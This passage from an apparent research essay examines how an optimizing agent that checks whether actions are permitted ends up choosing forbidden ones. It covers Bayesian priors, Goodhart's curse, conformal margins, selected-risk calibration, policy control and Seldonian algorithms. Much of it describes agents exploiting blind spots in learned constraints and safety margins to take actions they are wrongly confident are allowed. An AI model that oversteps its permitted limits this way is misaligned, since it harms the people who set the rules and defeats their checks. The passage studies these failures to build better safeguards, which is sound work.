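Value can also change the prior for slack. In the population with a mean slack of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, suppose value has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with slack. Each extra unit of value lowers the expected slack by half a unit. If the check estimates slack at 0 with an error standard deviation of 1, the probability that the action is forbidden is 19% at a value of 0, 50% at a value of 2 and 81% at a value of 4. An agent that ignored value would put the probability at 24% in all three cases.

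Mudd and colleagues simulated a related problem, which they call hidden selection. A company launches a product change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, and then estimates its effect on one measure while ignoring the other. When the true effects on the two measures were positively correlated, the standard Bayesian estimate shrank the estimated effects of launched changes too much, and this error grew with the correlation. When the correlation is negative, as it is between value and slack on the clerk's list, we expect the estimate to shrink too little and leave the agent too optimistic about slack.

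### How wrong the prior can be

An agent that takes value into account needs to know how value relates to permission among the most valuable actions, but it has little data on those actions. In the example, only about one candidate in 430 is worth 4 or more, so a random sample of 1,000 past actions would contain about two of them.

A modest error in the prior has a large effect for high-value actions. Suppose the agent believes that forbidden actions are worth 1 more on average than permitted ones, when the true difference is 2. For a passing action worth 2, it calculates a 2.6% chance that the action is forbidden, when the true chance is 4.1%. For one worth 4, it calculates 16%, when the true chance is 70%. The error hardly matters for ordinary actions, but an agent searching for value is led to the actions for which it matters most.

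Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, warns that priors that are vague about a quantity are "infinitely informative about themselves". A normal prior may allow a drug's effect to be almost anything, but it specifies exactly how often effects of each size occur. Senn estimates that establishing such a distribution from data would take dozens of true effects, and perhaps thousands. He proposes adding another level that treats the prior itself as uncertain, which he says is harder to do honestly than many people suppose.

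A second level can help a lot. If the agent gives equal weight to an average difference of 1 and one of 2, it calculates a 56% chance that the action worth 4 is forbidden, which is much closer to 70% than its original 16%. But this works only because the true difference is one of the two the agent considers. If it considered only differences of 0 and 1, its answer could never exceed 16%.

### Demski and Armstrong on realizability

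*Realizability* is the assumption that the agent's list of hypotheses contains the true one. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), largely because it relies on this assumption. An agent is a small part of the world and cannot hold a complete model of it, so none of its hypotheses is likely to be exactly true.

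Demski asks what "predictable" means in the claim that Bayesian reasoning prevents predictable disappointment. If it means predictable from the agent's own prior, the claim is true by definition. But someone who keeps a record might notice that the agent's estimates are consistently too high, and a useful guarantee would rule this out too. That requires calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, which Bayesian updating does not guarantee when every hypothesis the agent considers is false.

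For example, suppose an agent thinks that either 1% or 20% of some class of actions are forbidden, and considers both equally likely, when the true rate is 5%. After 200 rulings, ten of which found the action forbidden, the odds are about 37,000 to 1 in favor of 1%, because 1% fits the rulings much better than 20% does. The agent is now almost certain of a rate five times too low, though anyone could detect the error by comparing that rate with the 5% in its record.

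Demski therefore thinks that learning to be calibrated deals with regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian updating does. Learning to be calibrated does not deal with extremal Goodhart, because an agent cannot check its calibration on kinds of action it has rarely encountered.

Demski also doubts that giving the true hypothesis some weight is enough. Averaging several imperfect objectives produces another imperfect objective, and an optimizer may sacrifice one to satisfy the rest. Suppose an agent considers ten readings of a rule, gives each a weight of 10%, and finds an action that is permitted under every reading except the true one. It calculates a 90% chance that the action is permitted. If the weights are right, one in ten such actions will be forbidden, as the agent expects. But every such action is forbidden if people consistently mean the reading that the agent violates. By Demski's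 rough calculation, a hypothesis needs a weight above one half before it is certain to influence the choice.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, agreed that the method needs realizability but thought that one could secure it by construction. If we define the correct preferences as the output of a specified process, and the set of possible outputs is large enough, the set must contain the correct answer. He also argued that the threshold of one half depends on gains and losses being of similar size. If violating a reading does 99 times as much harm as the action does good, a reading with a weight above 1% is enough to block the action.

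Both points help, but neither makes the prior right. The village council could define a permitted purchase as one that it would approve after hearing all the facts. By definition, the true ruling is then among the possibilities, but the clerk still has to predict it, and her probabilities could be far off. The large losses possible under one reading of the rules change her decision only if she gives that reading enough weight. Armstrong allowed that people might be uncertain about their values in ways that an agent's model cannot include. Demski agreed that the extra information would reduce Goodhart effects, but he still preferred methods that work without realizability, partly because people may not have exact preferences for a process to find.

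### Cases in which the agent is wrongly sure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". He considers an agent that knows it may be wrong about what people value and avoids actions it is uncertain about. This caution protects people only if the agent is uncertain in the cases where it is wrong, and a wide search may find cases where it is confident but mistaken.

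Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate actions are forbidden, and the agent correctly doubts that 990 of those are permitted. It rejects every action it doubts, which leaves the 9,000 permitted actions and ten forbidden ones that it is wrongly sure are permitted. If it chose among these at random, it would pick a forbidden action about 0.1% of the time. But if the ten forbidden actions are the most valuable, an agent that picks the most valuable action will choose one of them every time.

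Yudkowsky adds that learning can make this worse. Suppose the clerk's instructions define a permitted purchase as one that the auditor would pass. At first she knows little about the auditor, so she stays well inside the limit and listens when councillors object. Once she learns exactly what the auditor checks, she is certain which purchases meet the definition, and she learns nothing more about this from the councillors' objections. If the auditor never looks at repair bills, she may now buy a van that breaks the council's limit and be certain that the purchase is permitted, because the definition is wrong even though her beliefs about the auditor are right.

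Making the agent permanently uncertain creates other problems. If no evidence can resolve its uncertainty, it cannot learn from objections either. If it is uncertain enough to allow for every possible mistake, it may never act, and the people who rely on it may start to make exceptions for cases that seem safe. Yudkowsky identifies a way to fail but does not show how often it happens, and he notes that nobody has set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

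### Hybrid shrinkage

Mudd and colleagues tested how shrinkage performs when the prior is wrong. Meta runs many randomized tests in which some users see a product change and others do not. The standard Bayesian method, *global shrinkage*, uses one normal prior for all tests. With a prior mean of zero, it multiplies each estimated effect by τ/(τ + σ²), where τ is now the prior variance and σ² is the error variance of that test.

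Their alternative, *hybrid shrinkage*, replaces τ by a separate figure for each test,

(estimate² + τ)/4,

so that larger estimates shrink by a smaller proportion. With τ and σ² both equal to 1, the two methods give:

| Raw estimate | Global shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

In simulations, they selected the tests that passed a significance threshold and compared the estimates with the true effects:

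- When the prior was right, global shrinkage had no bias among the selected tests, as the theory predicts. Hybrid shrinkage did somewhat worse but much better than the raw estimates.
- When the true effects averaged more than the prior assumed, global shrinkage was still better for small differences. For larger ones it pulled the estimates down too far, and hybrid shrinkage was more accurate.
- When very large true effects were more common than the normal prior allowed, global shrinkage could be worse than no correction at all. Hybrid shrinkage remained better than the raw estimates.
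- Under hidden selection, hybrid shrinkage had less bias than global shrinkage as the correlation grew, but a larger mean squared error.

They also used 167 real tests that Meta had repeated on new samples. Global shrinkage reduced the average absolute difference between the estimate and the repeated result by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. In a shorter version under the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that intervals meant to be right 90% of the time were right 92% of the time without shrinkage and 91% with either method. Selection apparently did little damage to the raw intervals in this collection, so the collection was not a demanding test of the correction.

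Hybrid shrinkage would need changes before it could correct estimates of slack. Mudd and colleagues shrink toward zero, which makes sense for product changes because most have little effect. Zero slack, however, is the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. Shrinking toward it makes the agent less sure about every action, but positive estimates stay positive, so no pass would become a fail unless the agent also required a higher probability that an action is permitted.

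The method also barely shrinks the largest estimates, because it assumes that errors are normal and that some true effects are very large. If the errors in a permission check are heavy-tailed, a very high estimated slack is more likely to come from a very large error, so the largest estimates need the most correction. The estimates alone may not show which assumption is right, because a large true value and a large error can produce the same estimate. Meta could find out by repeating its tests, but an agent would need independent rulings on the actions it selects.

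## Whether calibrated uncertainty about the boundary removes the bias

The proof that a Bayesian agent will not be surprised on average assumes that its prior is correct. Calibration is easier to check than the prior, because an agent's estimates can be compared with a record of past rulings. But every record covers a particular set of actions, and an agent that is well calibrated on those actions can still be badly overconfident about others.

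### Calibrated over which actions

Suppose the clerk rates 10,000 vans as 95% likely to be within the limit and later learns what each one cost.

| Vans she rated at 95% | Number | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000 | 95% |
| Those closest to the limit | 1,000 | 70% |
| Those close to the limit that she would have bought | 100 | 40% |

She is calibrated over typical vans, overconfident about vans near the limit, and most overconfident about the vans she would select. She could become calibrated for each group by rating the vans near the limit at 70% and the rest at 97.8%. She would still give a 70% rating to vans whose actual chance is 40%. Since she acts only on the vans she selects, she needs to be calibrated over those.

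Two results that seem to show ordinary calibration is enough do not cover the clerk's choice. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, if predictions are calibrated, a decision maker does best to act as if they were correct. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives similar guarantees for predictions with many possible outcomes, provided that the decision maker has a limited number of actions. Both concern someone who receives one prediction and chooses a response to it, such as whether to buy a particular van, whereas the clerk compares thirty vans and also looks at their value. If value carries information about slack that the prediction leaves out, the vans she picks will differ from other vans with the same prediction.

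### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* sets a safety margin from errors on held-out cases, which were not used to build the check. The error is the estimated slack minus the true slack, so a positive error means the check overestimated the slack. With m held-out errors and a tolerance of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

Suppose the clerk has 99 held-out vans and sets α at 10%, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is £800, she accepts a new van only when its estimated slack is at least £800.

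The method assumes that the new van is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, which means that all orderings of the 100 vans are equally likely. The new van's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't require normal errors or a good mechanic, though a bad mechanic makes the margin larger.

The margin *covers* a van if the van's error is no larger than the margin. A covered van that passes is permitted, so a forbidden van can pass only if the margin fails to cover it. That happens for at most 10% of random vans, so at most 10% of all vans are forbidden and pass. The share of forbidden vans among those that pass can be higher. If only 20% of vans pass, up to half of those could be forbidden.

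In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) build a conformal margin into the optimizer. The margin is wider where a second model predicts larger errors, so it reflects uncertainty about where the boundary lies. They prove that a solution the optimizer accepts is permitted with a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that, among permitted actions and among forbidden ones, the margin is as likely to cover those that pass the optimizer's check as those that fail it.

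A forbidden action passes the check only when the margin fails to cover it, so this assumption can hold for forbidden actions only if none of them ever pass. Coverage alone is not enough either. Suppose 90% of candidates are forbidden, and the margin covers 90% of permitted actions and 90% of forbidden ones. If the remaining forbidden actions, 9% of all candidates, all pass, then at least 47% of accepted actions are forbidden even without an optimizer, since the permitted actions that pass are at most 10% of all candidates.

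### A square with one neglected coordinate

Thind and colleagues show how completely an optimizer can defeat the margin. In their example, an action is a point (u, v) in the unit square. The true rule is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned rule is v ≤ 1, which omits u just as the company's delegate ignored price. The true slack is 1 − u − v and the estimated slack is 1 − v, so the estimate is too high by u.

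If the held-out points are spread evenly over the square, the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a margin with 90% coverage is close to 0.9. The agent may then choose any point with v ≤ 0.1.

Suppose the agent maximizes v − βu, where β varies from task to task. It always chooses the highest available v, which is 0.1. If β is positive, it also chooses the lowest u, and the resulting point (0, 0.1) is well within the permitted region. If β is negative, it chooses the highest u, and the resulting point (1, 0.1) is forbidden because u + v is 1.1. The violation rate is therefore the share of tasks in which β is negative, which can be anything from 0 to 1, while the coverage over random points stays exactly at the level the margin was set to achieve.

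| Points, with a margin of 0.9 | Share that are forbidden |
|---|---|
| Random points that pass | 5% |
| Random points that pass and are very close to the learned line | 10% |
| Points the optimizer chooses | Anything from 0% to 100% |

Raising the coverage to 99% makes the violation smaller but doesn't change the violation rate. The margin becomes 0.99, the agent moves to (1, 0.01), and u + v falls from 1.1 to 1.01.

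The problem arises because the margin averages over u, while the agent's choice depends on u. Thind and colleagues show that it isn't caused by the learned rule being too lenient everywhere. If the learned rule is instead v ≤ ½, the best fit that ignores u, its error is u − ½, which averages zero. The margin is then about 0.4, but the agent again chooses v = 0.1, and the same corner is forbidden. The Bayesian proof avoids this problem by conditioning on everything that affects the choice.

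### Why reweighting the held-out cases fails

If the actions an agent selects differ from the held-out ones, an obvious remedy is to give more weight to the held-out cases that resemble them. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) develop this approach for protein engineers who train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose better ones. The model's predictions determine which protein is proposed next, so the new protein isn't exchangeable with the measured ones. The researchers call this *feedback covariate shift*.

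The method weights each case by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the agent would select such a case divided by the probability that it would appear in the held-out data. If large purchases make up 1% of the held-out data and 20% of what the agent selects, each large purchase gets a weight of 20 and each small one a weight of about 0.8. The right weights restore coverage on average across the selected cases.

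The ratio exists only if everything the agent might select could also have appeared in the original data. In the square, the agent always selects a point with v exactly equal to 0.1. A random point has zero probability of landing on that line, so the ratio would require dividing by zero.

Thind and colleagues prove that this is typical when the learned rule holds exactly at the selected action. The proof assumes the errors are continuously distributed, so no single value has positive probability. The learned rule has a different line for each margin, and since these lines do not overlap, only countably many can contain a positive share of the random points. The margin is one of the held-out errors, so the probability that it corresponds to one of those lines is zero. The ratio fails even if only some of the selected actions are on the line. In one of their studies, 64% of selected decisions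 were on the line for one system and 70% for another.

Randomizing the agent's choice slightly makes the ratio defined, but the ratio may not be useful. For example, if the agent chose at random within 0.001 of the forbidden corner in each direction, only about one or two held-out points in a million would be relevant.

### A reactor, a chemical plant and a water network

Thind and colleagues tested the margin on three simulated systems. The first is a reactor that makes benzene from methane, the second is the Williams–Otto plant, a standard test problem in chemical engineering, and the third is a model of Hanoi's water network in which the optimizer chooses pipe diameters. For each system, they learned one constraint from data, let an optimizer choose designs for 200 objectives in each of five runs, and used the simulator to check whether each design was really permitted.

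| System | What the rule requires | Violation rate without a margin | Violation rate with the margin | Coverage of random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | Minimum benzene output | 0.488 | 0.485 | 89–94% |
| Williams–Otto plant | Minimum product flow | 0.366 | 0.352 | 90–92% |
| Hanoi network | Minimum pressure at every junction | 0.507 | 0.485 | 90–92% |

The margin covered about 90% of random inputs, as intended, yet hardly reduced violations. Six of the fifteen runs had slightly more violations with the margin than without it. In two of those, the margin was negative and so loosened the rule. In the other four, it tightened the rule, but the optimizer moved to other designs that were forbidden slightly more often.

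Thind and colleagues had fitted the learned rules to be cautious at most training points, so the rules already had much of the safety that a margin would normally add. This helps explain why the added margin changed so little. The researchers also designed two of their five families of objectives to steer the optimizer toward places where the learned rule was too optimistic, so the violation rates are not estimates of what ordinary objectives would produce.

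The comparison with unselected points equally close to the learned line, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate experiment with ordinary random objectives on the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant. It measured coverage at those points, at random inputs and at the designs the optimizer selected. The learned rule was either a formula or a small neural network, and the margin was either constant or, as in Ovalle and colleagues' method, wider where a second network expected larger errors. These are three of the six combinations tested, each with a target of 90% and five runs:

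| Combination | Random inputs | Unselected points near the line | Selected designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, neural network, constant margin | 96–99% | 86–99% | 19–60% |
| Reactor, neural network, varying margin | 96–99% | 79–93% | 17–46% |
| Williams–Otto, formula, constant margin | 90% | 99–100% | 74–78% |

Across all six combinations, coverage at the selected designs was below 90% in 26 of 30 runs. It was usually 12 to 70 percentage points lower than at the unselected points near the boundary. An agent could therefore test its margin on borderline cases, find it adequate, and still be wrong about most of its choices.

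The varying margin, which was supposed to allow for uncertainty, had the lowest figure, 17%. As in Yudkowsky's argument, an optimizer may favor places where the estimated uncertainty is too low. But the varying margin did much better with the formula on the reactor, covering 94% to 100% of selected designs in four runs and 80% in the fifth. A varying margin may help if the uncertainty estimate happens to be accurate for the designs the optimizer selects.

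Thind and colleagues then added to the objective a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a point well inside the true boundary. As they strengthened the penalty, coverage at the selected designs rose and reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. Since the learned rule and the margin stayed the same, the loss of coverage depended on where the objective sent the optimizer.

### The cost of stricter margins

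One response is to ask for more coverage than one needs. Thind and colleagues tried this on the reactor with a constant margin:

| Target coverage | Coverage at selected designs, formula | Coverage at selected designs, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50–68% | 15–51% |
| 90% | 53–71% | 19–60% |
| 95% | 58–78% | 46–74% |
| 98% | 63–80% | 46–84% |
| 99% | 100% | 76–96% |

With the formula, raising the target from 90% to 99% finally covered every selected design but made the objective 20% to 26% worse. With the neural network, the same change made the objective 3% to 12% worse, and coverage still fell short of 99% in every run.

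The held-out errors don't show how large the errors are where the optimizer ends up, so they don't justify concluding that stricter margins barely help the formula, as the results up to 98% alone might suggest, or that 99% is a safe rule of thumb, as the last row alone might suggest. A constant margin also has to be large enough for the worst place the optimizer might go, so it restricts every other choice by the same amount.

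### Testing the decisions the optimizer returns

Thind and colleagues propose checking the actions the optimizer selects. Their method, *selected-risk calibration*, draws a random sample of objectives, lets the optimizer choose an action for each under a proposed margin, and checks whether each action is actually permitted. Each unit in the sample is an objective paired with the action chosen for it. Future objectives from the same source are exchangeable with the sampled ones, so the reasoning that failed for random actions is valid here.

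They set a target of at most 12% violations and tested each margin on 300 objectives. They certified a margin only if at most 19 of the 300 choices, or 6.3%, were forbidden. The cutoff is below 12% because an unsafe margin could pass by luck. A margin with a true violation rate of 12% would average 36 violations and would have 19 or fewer less than one time in 800. They tested 40 margins, so the probability of certifying any unsafe one was at most 40/800, or 5%.

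The method also requires choosing which margins to test, and choosing the one with the fewest violations would favor margins that had few by chance. Thind and colleagues therefore used different objectives for choosing and certifying each margin.

Thind and colleagues certified 28 of the 40 margins on the methane reactor and the Williams–Otto plant. They checked 22 of these again on 200 new objectives each, and the highest violation rate was 0.050. They also checked eight of the rejected margins, whose rates were between 0.13 and 0.20. When they repeated the certification on new objectives, 39 of the 40 verdicts were the same. The verdict changed only for the margin with the 0.050 rate, which had 18 violations in the first test and 28 in the second.

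A certificate only accepts or rejects a margin. To improve the margins, Thind and colleagues fitted a correction to the errors at selected designs and at points near the learned line. The table compares violation rates when each method gave up as much of the objective as Ovalle and colleagues' margin did:

| Method, at equal cost | Reactor | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of Ovalle and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
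| Same margin, with its uncertainty model retrained on the extra points | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Requiring agreement among several learned rules | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Correction fitted to the errors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Data about selected designs helped even the older method on two of the systems, but the fitted correction made better use of that data. On Hanoi, where the learned rule was very accurate, some simpler methods did as well or slightly better. The correction still had to give something up to be cautious. When it could give up only a quarter as much, its violation rates were 42%, 18% and 35%, all above the 12% target.

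Mandi and colleagues use a related idea during training. Their program predicts the constraints, solves the problem, and checks the solution against the true constraints. If the solution is forbidden, one penalty trains the program to predict constraints that exclude it. A second penalty keeps the program from excluding the true best solution, and the user sets the weight of each penalty. The program is therefore trained on the forbidden solutions that its predicted constraints wrongly allow, but the method doesn't guarantee how often the trained program will still violate the true constraints.

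Selected-risk calibration needs a reliable way to check the truth. Thind and colleagues used the simulator 1,500 times to choose one margin and 300 times to certify it. The company could do something similar by drawing 300 typical requests, letting the delegate propose a purchase for each, and having the manager and the board rule on the proposals before anyone spends money. This would be slow, and the certificate would be only as reliable as the rulings.

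The certificate also holds only if future objectives resemble the sampled ones. If the probability of some set of objectives differs by as much as 10 percentage points between the two distributions, a 12% bound becomes 22%. The certificate also covers only the average rate. With five equally common families of objectives, an overall rate of 12% could mean 60% in one family and zero in the other four.

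The optimizer must also stay the same. A stronger optimizer, or the same one with more starting points, may find different actions and would need a new certificate. A company that replaced its delegate with a more capable one could not rely on the old delegate's record, even if the rules and purchase requests were unchanged.

These experimental results come from one preprint that simulated systems with at most eight variables. The counterexample and the proofs don't depend on the experiments, but it is an open question how much coverage an optimizer loses in other settings.

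### Comparing selected cases with selected cases

Other researchers have found ways to keep a conformal guarantee when someone chooses which cases to look at. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage may be far below its stated rate for cases someone picks as interesting. The remedy is to use only the held-out cases that remain exchangeable with the new case after selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops such guarantees, which hold given that a case was selected.

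Suppose the clerk picks the best-looking of thirty vans. To calibrate that choice, she can substitute each held-out van for the one she chose and keep its error only if it would also have looked best. If all the vans are independent draws from one market, about one in sixteen held-out vans (2/31) would. A 90% margin needs at least nine errors, so she needs about 140 held-out vans, or about 45,000 if she picks the best of 10,000. Calibrating the choice therefore takes more data as the search widens, and if the agent adjusts its action until it is exactly on the learned boundary, no held-out case will lie there.

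Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, instead require a guarantee for each action the agent may take. They give the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but not when it recommends surgery. If 95% of patients get a routine treatment that goes badly 2% of the time, and 5% get surgery that goes badly 60% of the time, 4.9% of all patients do badly. That meets a 5% limit on the average, even though most of the operations go badly. Zhu and colleagues would require the limit to hold separately among the patients given surgery.

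This is harder than calibrating for groups fixed in advance, because changing the margin for surgery also changes which patients get it. Zhu and colleagues adjust the thresholds for all the actions together and prove that the result holds for finite samples. In a test on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions, theirs was the only method that kept errors within 5% for every action. The outcome it could guarantee patients was slightly better than with other conformal methods, except for one that guarantees only average safety. But on average it could not rule out 3.4 of the four diagnoses, so the predictions behind these guarantees were not very informative.

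Their guarantees apply to a short list of recurring actions, such as "operate" or "quarantine". A delegate that makes a different purchase each time would have to group its purchases. Its estimates could then be calibrated for "buying equipment" as a group but wrong about whether it may buy the equipment it likes best.

Even an agent that is calibrated for each action it has taken may not know what would happen if it took that action in other circumstances. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) shows that controlling errors in the cases where an agent took an action need not control them across all the cases where it could have taken it. If the clerk buys from a certain dealer only when a van has a full service history, her good record with that dealer is weak evidence about his other vans.

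*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a much stronger condition, in which coverage holds for every possible action in every exact situation. An agent that chooses based only on the situation then cannot undermine the coverage, because the situation fixes the choice and the chosen action has the same guarantee as any other. This argument is close to the Bayesian proof and has a similar difficulty, since an agent rarely has enough data about any exact situation to know that the condition holds.

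### Measuring how far to depart from trusted behavior

An agent might avoid the problem by staying where its learned rule is accurate. Engineers often restrict an optimizer to a *trust region* around the data. Thind and colleagues tried one that kept each design within the convex hull of the training inputs, which means each design was a weighted average of designs in the data. The optimizer still violated the constraint at rates between 4.5% and 31.5% on the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, and it gave up more of the objective than any method in the previous comparison. The optimizer therefore found errors within the range of the data as well as outside it.

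Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, measure how large the trust region can be. They start with a trusted policy whose risk is known to be acceptable, and an optimized policy that may be unsafe. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between them exists and the agent can calculate it. For each action, the combined policy uses a probability proportional to

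min(optimized probability, β × trusted probability).

As β increases, the agent moves from the trusted policy toward the optimized one. Suppose the trusted policy makes an unusual purchase 1% of the time and the optimized policy does so 80% of the time. The combined policy then makes one 4.8% of the time with β = 1, 33% with β = 10, and 80% with β = 80 or more.

The agent can estimate the risk for each β by reweighting its record of trusted actions. Prinster and colleagues point out that picking the largest β that looks safe favors policies whose risk the agent has underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. Their method instead starts near the trusted policy, raises β step by step, and stops before the first value at which a cautious estimate of the risk exceeds the limit. If the limit is 10% and the estimates for β = 1, 2, 5 and 10 are 5%, 8%, 12% and 9%, the agent chooses 2.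 It can't choose 10, even though that estimate is below the limit, because the estimate for 5 exceeds it.

This makes the bias smaller without removing it entirely. If α is the limit and each action either breaks the rule or does not, the expected violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one recorded case were different. With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the experiments approximate them.

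In one experiment by Prinster and colleagues, a small language model proposed sequences like those in protein design. More than 80% of its later proposals broke the constraints without control, but their control method could keep the rate near a chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on unusable sequences, though limits that loose would make little sense for most rules about permission. In another experiment, on choosing which data to learn from, the method kept violations at a limit of 20% on three datasets.

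The method depends on the agent acting at random. An optimizer that always returns the single best point on a learned boundary has no likelihood ratio to cap. The trusted policy must also have some chance of taking every action the new policy may take, and if that chance is tiny, the record will contain few or no examples for estimating the risk. If the trusted policy makes an unusual purchase 1% of the time, a record of 1,000 purchases contains about ten of them. The agent must then rely mostly on those ten to estimate what happens when it makes such purchases a third of the time.

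## Margins and tests that allow for the search

An agent that always picks the best option from a list cannot use the method of Prinster and colleagues, and it may not have a reliable prior. We can still set its margin based on the size of the search, or test the action it picks with data that did not influence the choice.

### A margin that grows with the number of options

Suppose the check's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an action passes only if its estimated slack is at least m. The forbidden actions most likely to pass are those with a slack barely below zero, and each of these passes if its error exceeds m. If there are n of them, the chance that any passes is at most n times the chance that a single one does (the *union bound*). To keep that chance to at most 5%, we choose m so that a single error exceeds it with a probability of 0.05/n.

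| Forbidden actions just past the line | Margin | Chance that a permitted action passes: slack of 2 | Slack of 4 | Slack of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 2.94 | 17% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 3% | 54% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 0.04% | 9% | 75% |

The margin grows slowly, but it excludes many permitted actions. If the mechanic's errors have a standard deviation of £700, the clerk needs a margin of about £2,050 for thirty vans, so she must reject any van with an estimated cost above about £9,950. Better vans cost more, so she also rejects some of the best permitted ones.

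In return, the margin works regardless of how value is related to slack or to the errors, because if no forbidden action passes, even an agent that prefers forbidden actions cannot select one. The union bound also holds when the errors are correlated, although the margin is then larger than necessary. If all thousand errors were identical, a margin of 1.64 would be enough.

If some estimates are noisier than others, each action needs a margin in proportion to its own noise. With a thousand candidates, an action whose error has a standard deviation of 4 needs an estimated slack of 15.6. Wu and colleagues' confidence bound on cost also widens with uncertainty, but its multiplier does not grow with the number of options.

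### Errors in the tail

These margins depend on how often very large errors occur, and the agent has little data on that. An agent that uses a margin of 3.89 assumes that one error in 20,000 exceeds it, and an agent that uses 5.33 assumes that one in 20 million does.

Suppose that in one case in a thousand, perhaps because the mechanic looked up the wrong model, the error has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. The standard deviation of all the errors rises only to 1.01. For one action just past the line, the chance of a false permission rises from 5% to 5.03%. With a thousand such actions and a margin of 3.89, the chance of at least one false permission rises to 24%. With a million actions and a margin of 5.33, we would expect about 143 false permissions.

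Cantelli's inequality can be used to set a margin without assuming any particular distribution. It implies that an error with mean zero and standard deviation 1 exceeds m with probability at most 1/(1 + m²). But the margin is then 4.4 for one action, 141 for a thousand and 4,472 for a million, which would exclude nearly every action.

The tail matters less when each observation can take only two values. Suppose a rule limits how often an event may happen, and the agent has 1,000 independent records that show, for every option, whether the event would have happened. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(n/0.05)/2,000) for n options, which is 3.9 percentage points for one option, 7.0 for a thousand and 9.2 for a million. Few agents have such records for every action they might take.

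### When there are too many options to count

An agent that can adjust an action continuously has infinitely many options, so it cannot divide a 5% chance of error among them. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a separate guarantee for each option does not bound the chance of the optimizer's curse, and that doing so requires a bound that holds for all decisions at once.

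Such bounds usually depend on how flexible the set of decisions is. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (Lam and Qian, 2019) explains that in one common method, the margin grows with the square root of the number of decision variables. Given the same data, a problem with 100 variables then needs about ten times the margin of a problem with one.

Liu and colleagues add that such a margin may be much larger than necessary and that the flexibility of the decisions can be hard to measure. They instead evaluate each decision under the worst probability distribution within a certain distance of the data. For small distances, this adds a margin roughly proportional to how much the decision's outcomes vary. They prove that, with finitely many possible outcomes, one version of this method is the least cautious that still covers all decisions at a required rate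 as the data grow. With infinitely many outcomes, that version can fail, so they use a smoothed one.

A margin that covers every possible decision at once can be much larger than necessary. In one of Lam and Qian's examples, a weighted sum of independent standard normal quantities must stay below a limit 95% of the time, which requires its average to be 1.64 standard deviations below the limit. A common method instead requires the sum to stay below the limit for every combination of quantities inside a sphere that contains 95% of outcomes. With 100 quantities, that requires a margin of about 11.2 standard deviations, nearly seven times as much. Lam and Qian attribute the excess to certifying every decision when the optimizer returns only one.

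### Choosing with some data and testing with the rest

If the agent commits to one action before anyone tests it, the test's errors cannot have influenced the choice. Suppose an agent uses one check to pick an action from a thousand, and a second check with independent errors then examines only that action. To keep the chance of passing a forbidden action at 5%, the second check needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors, instead of the 3.89 it would need if it had also been used to pick the action. The second check helps less if its errors are not independent of the first's, as when two mechanics inspect the same car and both overlook a worn gearbox.

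*Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, put this idea into practice. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, introduced them in a preprint, and an article in *Science* followed in 2019. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behavior, which is above zero when a solution is unacceptable. If D is the data and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

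Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Slack is then −g, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of returning a forbidden solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the approach to language models, sets out the usual steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate solution.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, one that holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
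4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues tested such algorithms on two problems. The first was to predict the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

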